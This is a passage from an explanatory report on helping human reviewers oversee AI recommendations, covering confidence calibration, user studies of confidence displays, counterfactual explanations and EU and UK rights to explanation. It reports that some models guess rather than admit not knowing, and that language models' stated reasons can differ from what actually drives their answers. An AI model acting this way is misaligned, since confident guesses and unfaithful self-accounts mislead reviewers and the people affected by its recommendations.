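### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the cases it marks 80% should be right. Suppose the insurer's model gives each recommendation a confidence of 98%, 92% or 80%, and the insurer later finds out which of a day's 600 recommendations were right. One hundred of the patients have scanned pages in their records.

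| Stated confidence | Right, all cases | Right, typed records | Right, records with scanned pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 392 of 400 (98%) | 347 of 350 (99%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 92% | 138 of 150 (92%) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 80% | 40 of 50 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Total | 570 of 600 (95%) | 488 of 500 (98%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all cases but badly overconfident for patients with scanned pages, whose cases account for 18 of the day's 30 errors. This doesn't show up in the average because the model is slightly underconfident about everyone else.

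A common summary is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across the rows, ignoring whether each gap is positive or negative and weighting it by the row's number of cases. For all 600 cases together, the error is zero. For the scanned records, it is (50 × 8 + 30 × 12 + 20 × 15) ÷ 100, or 10.6 percentage points.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the figure separates right recommendations from wrong ones. If the model marked every case 95% and was right 95% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would be useless to a reviewer. The AUC measures this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The insurer's model has an AUC of about 0.74, counting ties as half.

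Real language models are in a similar range. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) cites an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task for one method based on repeated answers. It also gives an example in which confidence is well calibrated, but discarding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discards over half of the valid ones.

### How often current models guess

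A language model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and current models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions.

The firm's autumn 2026 results come from its benchmark page and two articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much computing the model uses for an answer.

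| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The most knowledgeable model may still guess more often than others when it doesn't know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model gets about 12% of questions wrong and doesn't commit to an answer on about 9%, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, guesses on only 8% of the questions it can't answer.

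*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy.

These questions test recall, while the insurer's model works from a patient's record. The insurer could test its model by removing the decisive page from 100 old records and counting how often the model recommends approval or refusal instead of requesting more information.

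### What numbers, words and colours do

Without a confidence figure, people have to judge an answer from its text, and they are not very good at it. Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025, cited in UC Irvine, 2025) asked 301 people to read answers and explanations from three language models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance, but the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them tell right from wrong.

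The researchers also had the models write explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They then analysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, whereas an insurance reviewer can at least open the record. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

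Those models are old, but more recent experiments also find limited benefits. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. Some saw a high or low confidence label, some saw "85%" or "30%", and others saw sources or hedged wording. High-confidence displays raised people's ratings of the answer's accuracy by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale, about the same effect as the answer being correct. Labels produced slightly more initial trust than percentages. Trust in the chatbot fell most when participants learned that an answer shown with high confidence was wrong.

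The researchers also interviewed eight people about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. If the insurer's reviewers read "98%" that way, the figure would discourage them from checking the answer, which is their job.

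A more detailed display can have this effect too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. One group saw no measure of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a single score on a red bar, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

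| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One overall score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but shading significantly increased agreement. People who saw a score for each step checked less. They searched the web less and clicked on links for an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% among people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. But these people were no more accurate, so the scores at best worked as well as checking. The model's scores may also have been overconfident, which would have limited the benefit of any display.

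*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) found that labelling a forecaster's confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" changed people's decisions even when the forecast already showed its uncertainty in numbers. When confidence was low, people were generally more likely to take the precaution if the forecast risk was 25%, but less likely if it was 50% or 75%. The effect of "medium" was inconsistent, and adding symbols to the labels made no meaningful difference.

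Explaining why the model is uncertain may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI displayed high certainty. Explaining the uncertainty didn't change people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Trials of prediction sets

Prediction sets have shown better results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports trials with 600 people and 42,500 responses. People classified items more accurately with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists or no help. A prediction set grows when the model is less confident, so people can learn something about a case's difficulty from the set's length. They did not become consistently faster, though, and on two of the three tasks the model alone was more accurate than people using it.

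*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy less on groups for which the model was weaker. Accuracy even fell for some of these groups when the researchers adjusted the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still don't understand well how people use prediction sets, and warns against drawing a general rule about the best error rate from any single experiment.

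The insurer's reviewers would often learn little from the sets, because there are only three possible answers and a list of two tells them little more than that the model is unsure. The method suits decisions with many options, such as choosing among 20 diagnoses.

### When reviewer and model struggle with the same cases

A calibrated confidence score shows a reviewer which cases are doubtful, but the reviewer still has to decide those cases correctly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people accept high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

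Medicine shows signs of the same overlap. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus. When wrong AI guidance led examiners to change a correct decision, they tended to be less confident, and the AI's assessment was often unstable too. Examiners shown a low confidence figure in these cases would have learned that the case was hard, which they seem to have sensed already.

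The insurer's reviewers can judge a case like this better than the model because they can read the scanned letter, which the model can't. A low confidence score would prompt them to check the letter. But the score doesn't account for the letter's contents, so it may well be high.

### Fitting the figure to the reviewer

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that better-calibrated confidence figures have not reliably improved decisions, and that in one experiment people did better with figures that had been deliberately distorted. One explanation is that the reviewer has information the model lacks, so a figure that is right on average can be wrong for the cases the reviewer feels sure about.

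A confidence figure can be calibrated overall and still mislead a reviewer. Suppose the model marks a group of refusals 90%, and 90% of them are right. The reviewer feels sure about half of them, of which 85% are right, and unsure about the other half, of which 95% are right. A sensible reviewer will rely most on the refusals that both they and the model are confident about, but these are more often wrong than the others. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) showed mathematically that calibrating the figure separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence prevents this problem. The screen would then show 85% for the first half and 95% for the second.

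Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence figure and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in three of the groups, but the researchers varied which cards people saw, so that one of these groups got a misleading impression of the pile that conflicted with the AI's figure. Among participants who started with the wrong guess, those in the other two groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess.

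The practical fix achieved much less. When the researchers recalculated the misleading group's figures using data on 302 people's own confidence, the rate of best guesses rose by about two percentage points. They suggest that more data or finer adjustments could increase the gain. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that, in theory, well-matched figures make it possible to learn more quickly when to rely on the AI.

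People can also adjust to a badly calibrated confidence figure themselves if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and found out the answer after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the researchers reversed the figure, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

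The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors within minutes. An insurance reviewer encounters three errors a day and would need more than eight working days to see that many, even if someone pointed out every one.

### When to show the figure

Showing the confidence figure on every case is the simplest choice, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* calls for outputs to come with confidence scores. But a high figure can reassure reviewers too much. In the calibration table, eight of the 30 errors are marked 98%. Suppose the figure leads reviewers to catch 80% of the errors with lower figures but only 20% of those eight. They would then correct about 19 errors a day, compared with 18 without the figure. If they stopped checking the 98% cases altogether, they would correct between 17 and 18, slightly fewer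 than without the figure.

Correcting the confidence figure for scanned records could matter more than how the screen displays it. The 50 scanned cases marked 98% would then show 90%, so reviewers would look more closely at them, including the five that contain errors. With the same assumed catch rates, reviewers would correct about 22 errors a day.

The insurer could instead show the figure only when it is low. Reviewers would then never see "98%", but they would soon learn that a missing figure means high confidence. The mammography readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them, and insurance reviewers could similarly miss more errors in cases shown without a figure.

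The third option, showing the figure only after reviewers record their own judgement, seems to fit the insurer's screen best, since the screen already asks for that judgement first. The figure then can't influence their first reading of the record, but reviewers may still change their answer too easily when the model disagrees with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis of 27 people, that those less confident in their first answer were more likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI.

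Reviewers could also record how sure they are, giving the insurer the data it needs to adjust the confidence figure to them. At three seconds per case, this would take 30 minutes a day, leaving 95 of the 125 spare minutes. To avoid the confusion that Warren and colleagues found, the screen could explain the figure in words, such as "of 100 past refusals like this one, 80 were right". None of these experiments compared the three options directly, so it makes sense for the insurer to try more than one.

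### How often to recalibrate

The insurer should recalibrate whenever the model changes, because a new version can give the same cases different confidence scores. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should re-evaluate human oversight at each update, since a change can make reviewers' training obsolete, but it doesn't specify how often to do so between updates. Calibration can also drift without a model change, for example if a hospital starts sending scanned letters instead of typed ones.

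Reviewers' decisions are a poor standard for the check because reviewers miss some of the model's errors. If they caught 60%, they would find about 11 of the 18 errors in the scanned records, and the model would appear to be right in 89% of those cases instead of 82%. The insurer needs a sample in which someone has established the right answer more carefully than a six-minute review allows.

Checking 100 scanned cases would measure an accuracy of 82% with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. That is enough to show that the model's average stated confidence for these records, about 93%, is too high, but not enough to correct each row of the table separately. At 20 minutes per case, the check would take 2,000 minutes, or all the remaining spare time for 21 working days. Without more staff, the insurer could recheck its scanned records about once a month at most, and only if no other cases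 needed the spare time.

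## Counterfactual explanations: how they are computed and what they tell a reviewer

A low confidence figure can only warn the reviewer that the refusal of the knee scan is doubtful, while a counterfactual explanation might show where to look. It describes a change in the facts of a case that would have changed the model's recommendation, such as adding six weeks of physiotherapy to the record. That gives the reviewer a good reason to open the one letter that the model couldn't read. We know much less about how well this works in practice, because researchers have mostly tested counterfactuals on members of the public, and some counterfactuals are wrong.

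### Searching for the nearest altered case

The standard method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. It is meant to explain automated decisions without describing the inside of the model, which may contain millions of numbers. Each explanation has the same form: the model returned one score because certain facts had certain values, and it would have returned another if those facts had been different "and all other variables had remained constant".

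To find the different values, a computer searches for the altered case that is closest to the real one and gets the desired score. It looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the real case, written as a list of numbers, and x′ is an altered version of it.
- f(x′) is the score that the model gives the altered case. The model itself stays the same throughout.
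- y′ is the target score, such as a pass mark. The squared term is zero when the altered case hits the target and grows as it misses.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two cases, which penalises large changes.
- λ sets how much missing the target counts compared with distance.

In practice, the computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

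The distance has to put different kinds of facts on one scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each fact by that fact's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. For income, this deviation is the typical gap between a past applicant's income and the median income. If incomes vary a lot, a rise of a few thousand counts as a small change. Counterfactuals found with this distance also tend to change only a few facts, which makes them easier to read.

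### One refused loan, two answers

Suppose a bank approves loan applicants who reach 0.5 on this score:

score = 0.5 + 0.02 × (income in thousands − 30) − 0.15 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 28 and one missed payment scores 0.5 − 0.04 − 0.15 = 0.31, so the model recommends refusal. With an income of 37.5, the applicant would pass despite the missed payment. They would also pass with no missed payments and an income of 30. Removing only the missed payment would raise the score to 0.46, which is still too low to pass.

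Suppose the search can change only income, and the median absolute deviation of incomes is 10. At λ = 10, the search leaves the income at 28, because any increase would add more to the distance penalty than it would take off the penalty for missing the target score. At λ = 100 it raises the income to 36.25, with a score of 0.475, and at λ = 1,000 to 37.375, with a score of 0.4975. As λ grows, the income approaches 37.5 but never reaches it, so the bank should round the result up and check that it passes.

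When missed payments can change too, which answer is nearest depends on how changes are scaled. The table gives the distance to each answer if the deviation for missed payments is 1.

| Deviation of incomes | Income 37.5, one missed payment | Income 30, no missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

If applicants' incomes vary widely, the nearest counterfactual is a higher income, and if they vary less, it is a clean payment record. The applicant and the model are the same in both rows, and only the other applicants differ. The calculation may fail on real loan data, because if more than half of applicants have no missed payments, the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero and the formula divides by zero. Someone at the bank then has to choose another scale, and that choice may well change the explanation.

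People also don't always prefer the nearest counterfactual. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025), 20 crowd-workers imagined that a bank had refused them a loan and chose between pairs of suggested changes. They preferred the nearer one in 63.81% of cases. The figure might be higher for ordinary pairs, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs on which two measures of distance disagreed. People differed a lot in what they found hard to change. One would rather move from a private employer to the government than borrow less. Some accepted a suggestion only because the alternative required an implausibly large change.

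For this reason, Wachter and colleagues favour giving people several counterfactuals. Running the search from different random starting points can produce them, since each run may end at a different one. The bank could tell its applicant about both the raise and the clean record, and the applicant could decide which is more realistic.

### What the applicant needs and what the reviewer needs

Applicants, who are sometimes legally entitled to an explanation, mainly want to know what to do next. Reviewers instead want to know whether the recommendation depends on a fact that is disputed, irrelevant or mistaken, and the nearest counterfactual may not tell them.

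If the applicant says the missed payment is the bank's error, the reviewer can delete it and run the model again. The score rises to 0.46, so the model would recommend refusal whether or not the applicant is right. For someone with an income of 31, the same correction would raise the score from 0.37 to 0.52 and change the recommendation, so the reviewer of that case should settle the dispute before deciding.

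The knee scan case is similar, except that the fact is missing from the record rather than disputed. Adding physiotherapy to the record and rerunning the model would show that the refusal depends on the missing entry. It would not show whether the patient had physiotherapy, so the reviewer still has to open the letter to find out.

Counterfactuals can also reveal that a model's output depends on a fact that should be irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. For black students, these included changing their race to white, which shows that their predicted grades depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone doesn't show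 that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the outcome. The insurer could change only a patient's postcode and run the model again, but an unchanged recommendation would show only that that particular change made no difference for that patient. To find bias across many cases, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis.

When the model is a language model, one run of each prompt may not be enough. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in another model, edits the prompt, and compares 30 responses from before the edit with 30 from after it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short program and misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of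 30. The names had misled the model, although they didn't affect the calculation. A full investigation of 5 to 15 edits costs roughly $1 to $2. The insurer probably wouldn't do this for all 600 cases a day, but it could easily afford it for the disputed ones.

### What user studies have found

Counterfactuals have helped people somewhat in experiments, though less than their popularity among researchers might suggest. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people tried to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. The app used five facts, such as the drinker's weight and units drunk. Participants made predictions for 40 drinkers, seeing the app's answer after each, and then for 40 more without feedback. During the first 40, one group also saw counterfactuals, for example that three units instead of four would have kept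 John under the limit. A second group saw causes ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw only the outcome.

| What participants saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% |
| Cause | 61.4% |
| Outcome only | 59.0% |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. Half the drinkers were over the limit, so random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Even the best group did not understand the app very well. People who saw counterfactuals trusted the app more than those who saw causes, but not significantly more than the control group did.

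Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, cite this ordering (counterfactual, causal, control) as the human result that simulated participants should reproduce. They gave 14 AI models an artificial version of the task, and eight reproduced the ordering. This is evidence about how well AI models can stand in for people, and it doesn't make the human result more certain. Kenny and colleagues want simulations to complement user testing, not replace it.

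A later experiment found less benefit from ordinary counterfactuals. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with an AI's help. Participants saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual house or a range of counterfactual houses. Only those who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those without an explanation. Those who saw a single counterfactual also did better, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.079), and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. None of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's output for a new house.

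Participants who had seen ranges also chose to let the AI decide, rather than give their own estimate, significantly more often than the control group. This was mostly sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. For an insurer's reviewers, though, it would be harmful whenever the model is wrong. The groups relied on the AI about equally when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

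There is little evidence on how people respond to these explanations when the AI is wrong, and it is not encouraging. Warren, Keane and Byrne describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the recommended dose with an alternative felt they understood the app better, but they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people over-relied on the AI about as much with explanations that compared its choice with the one a person was likely to make as they did with ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, the alternative was even worse, which may have made the AI's choice look good.

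None of these experiments tested professional reviewers on cases from their own work. A review cited by Warren, Keane and Byrne found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user testing, and about 7% tested specific properties of the method they proposed. Professionals may well react differently from the public. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025), 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals, and those with medical or machine-learning backgrounds rated them differently from the rest. That experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether either group would catch more errors.

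### When other facts change

People tend to assume that a counterfactual will stay valid when other facts change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a bank refuses a 32-year-old a loan and advises her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies. She assumes that the advice will still hold then and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt. She may also assume that similar applicants would get the same advice. If the model is complex, any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, it could approve a 32-year-old with $14,000 and refuse a 34-year-old with the same balance.

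According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026), nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the stated change would alter the outcome if everything else stayed the same. A stronger guarantee would hold whatever the other facts were. Amgoud and Cooper proved that no method can always provide one, because for some models and cases no such explanation exists.

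Günther and colleagues offer a test between these two extremes. A counterfactual is stable if each fact has a range around its suggested value, and every combination of values within those ranges still gets the new outcome. The loan applicant's nearest counterfactual fails this test because it lies exactly on the pass mark. An income of 37.4 with one missed payment scores 0.498. If the bank suggests an income of 40 instead, the applicant can fall short of that and still pass with any income above 37.5, but a second missed payment would still lower the score to 0.4. Suggesting the smallest change therefore conflicts with suggesting one that will last.

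The bank should state the range along with the suggestion. In a sample card by Günther and colleagues, based on German credit data, the applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would be enough as long as they don't open a checking account. According to the card, their housing doesn't matter, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might. The researchers could work this out exactly because the model was a simple decision tree. With a more complex model, the bank can vary the other facts within likely limits and run the model on each version. This can find failures but usually can't prove that there are none. It also doesn't help if the bank replaces the model before the applicant comes back.

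### Impossible and impractical changes

Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. In the law school example, the data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, and the search suggested values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the nearest result. One student then needed an earlier grade average of −1.6, because the variables were not yet on a common scale. Scaling the distance kept the grades within a normal range.

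The loan example has the same problem. With an income deviation of 5 and no limits on the values, the nearest counterfactual keeps the income at 28 and reduces missed payments from one to about −0.27. Running separate searches with missed payments fixed at zero and at one gives the two sensible answers.

Other suggestions are possible in principle but useless or dangerous to the person who receives them. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) give the example of advising an 80-year-old with a heart condition to take up intensive running to reduce the risk of diabetes. They recommend searching only over facts that people can change, then using rules to reject unsuitable advice. If nothing in the case can change, a counterfactual adds little. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which tested explanations for smart homes on 17 people, found that counterfactual and causal explanations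 differed only in wording in such situations.

These safeguards suit the applicant's version but could hide what a reviewer needs to see. If the search can't change race, age or postcode, it will never show that the recommendation depends on them. The insurer should therefore run two searches. The one for patients should suggest only changes that use possible values and that the person could safely make. The one for reviewers should also use only possible values, but it should be able to change facts that nobody can change in real life.

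### When a language model describes its own counterfactual

Instead of running a search, one can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using seven models and three simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. They first recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew exactly which changes would alter the prediction.

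When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave one that worked but changed far too much. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. In the loan example, changing too much would mean suggesting an income of 60 and no missed payments, which would certainly pass, but the applicant would learn very little from it. Changing too little would mean suggesting an income of 35, which scores 0.45 and fails.

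Those models are now old, and newer ones do give some useful information about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other AI models then predicted how each would answer a similar case. Reading the explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap between the predictions they made without them and perfect predictions. But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. The study tested ordinary explanations, not counterfactuals, so it doesn't show that newer models have become good at finding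 the smallest change.

The way to test a counterfactual explanation is to make the change it describes and run the altered case in a new session, where the model can't see its earlier answer. A model's own account of what would change its answer is useful for suggesting which changes to try. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict more accurately which edits would change their behaviour, but they point out that anyone with access to the model can run the edit instead.

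The insurer's software can do this while a case waits in the queue, so it takes no reviewer time. For the knee scan, the screen might show "with six weeks of physiotherapy in the record, the model recommends approval in 10 of 10 runs" beside the note about the unread letter. At ten seconds per case, reading such a line for all 600 cases would take 100 minutes a day, slightly more than the 95 minutes to spare. Showing it only when the recommendation depends on a missing or disputed fact would make more sense.

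## When the law requires an explanation, and whether it must be counterfactual

A counterfactual that helps the reviewer could also help the patient. A patient who learns that six weeks of physiotherapy would have changed the recommendation knows which letter to send with an appeal. None of the main laws in the EU, the UK or the US requires an organisation to explain a refusal with a counterfactual, but several require some explanation, and the EU's highest court has said that a counterfactual could be enough.

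### A refused phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the courts call CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm argued that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in 2019, but CK received no further information and had to go back to court to have the ruling enforced. The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made little sense given that she had been refused.

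A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell a woman who had been refused a phone contract. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, at least when the decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The controller, which is the organisation responsible for the data processing, must provide the explanation. Here the controller was Dun & Bradstreet, even though the phone operator had refused the contract.

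The court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard. The explanation is required even if the system is complex. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted the firm to disclose its formula, CK's value for each factor and a year's worth of other scores, but the Court of Justice did not adopt that list.

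A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the person's. Austria had a rule that generally denied people access in such cases, and the court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" could cause trouble for organisations that use language models. The reasons a model writes may not be the ones that produced its recommendation, so an insurer that copies them into a refusal letter may not be explaining the procedure it actually applied. If the insurer has tested a counterfactual by rerunning the model, the counterfactual at least describes something the model does.

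### Why a counterfactual may be enough but isn't compulsory

For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court doesn't use that term. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

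Neither version makes a counterfactual explanation compulsory. "Could" leaves the choice to the national court, and "inter alia" (among other things) leaves room for other kinds of explanation. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which sets out what the GDPR requires, doesn't mention changes in the data. The judgment cites official guidelines under which an organisation should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. A clear account of the criteria could therefore be enough without a counterfactual.

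A single counterfactual might also explain too little. Under the judgment, people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that an income of 37.5 thousand would have been enough and never mention that a missed payment had counted against them. The bank would be safer listing the facts the model used and then giving two or three changes that would have led to approval.

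Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, cautions that the statement should be read in the context of CK's case, in which a possibly incorrect high score had led to a refusal. Radtke still expects counterfactuals to be suitable in other cases. Radtke also suggests explaining decisions by giving people limited access to the decision-making tool, so that an applicant could change the income or the missed payments and see the effect on the result.

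If a reviewer has properly considered the case, the decision is not solely automated, so the insurer may not owe the patient this explanation. That argument is much weaker if the reviewer only clicked "accept". The patient usually can't tell which happened.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, and that wording doesn't exclude decisions with a human reviewer. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, which includes employment, education and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one category on the list, critical infrastructure. An insurer that uses AI to screen requests for scans would have to check whether that use is on the list.

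The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention counterfactuals. For the knee scan, the insurer might write that a model screened the request and recommended refusal, that a reviewer agreed, and that the request was refused because there was no record of physiotherapy.

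Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke argues that, after CK's case, the GDPR provides most of that right, and Article 86 mainly adds the explanation of the system's role. This seems right for solely automated decisions. For decisions that a person has really reviewed, Article 86 probably adds more than Radtke suggests, because the GDPR right may not apply to them.

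The European Union's amendment to the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives this date for provisions without a date of their own.

Article 86 probably has very little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. The exemption for unmodified systems on the market by then, which include every system in use today, also seems to cover Article 86. A patient who asked for an explanation under Article 86 now would probably be refused, although the amendment doesn't address the article and a court could read the provisions differently.

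### The UK

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires safeguards for solely automated decisions with significant effects. The organisation must give the person information about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), explains what that information should contain. The ICO updated this guidance on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

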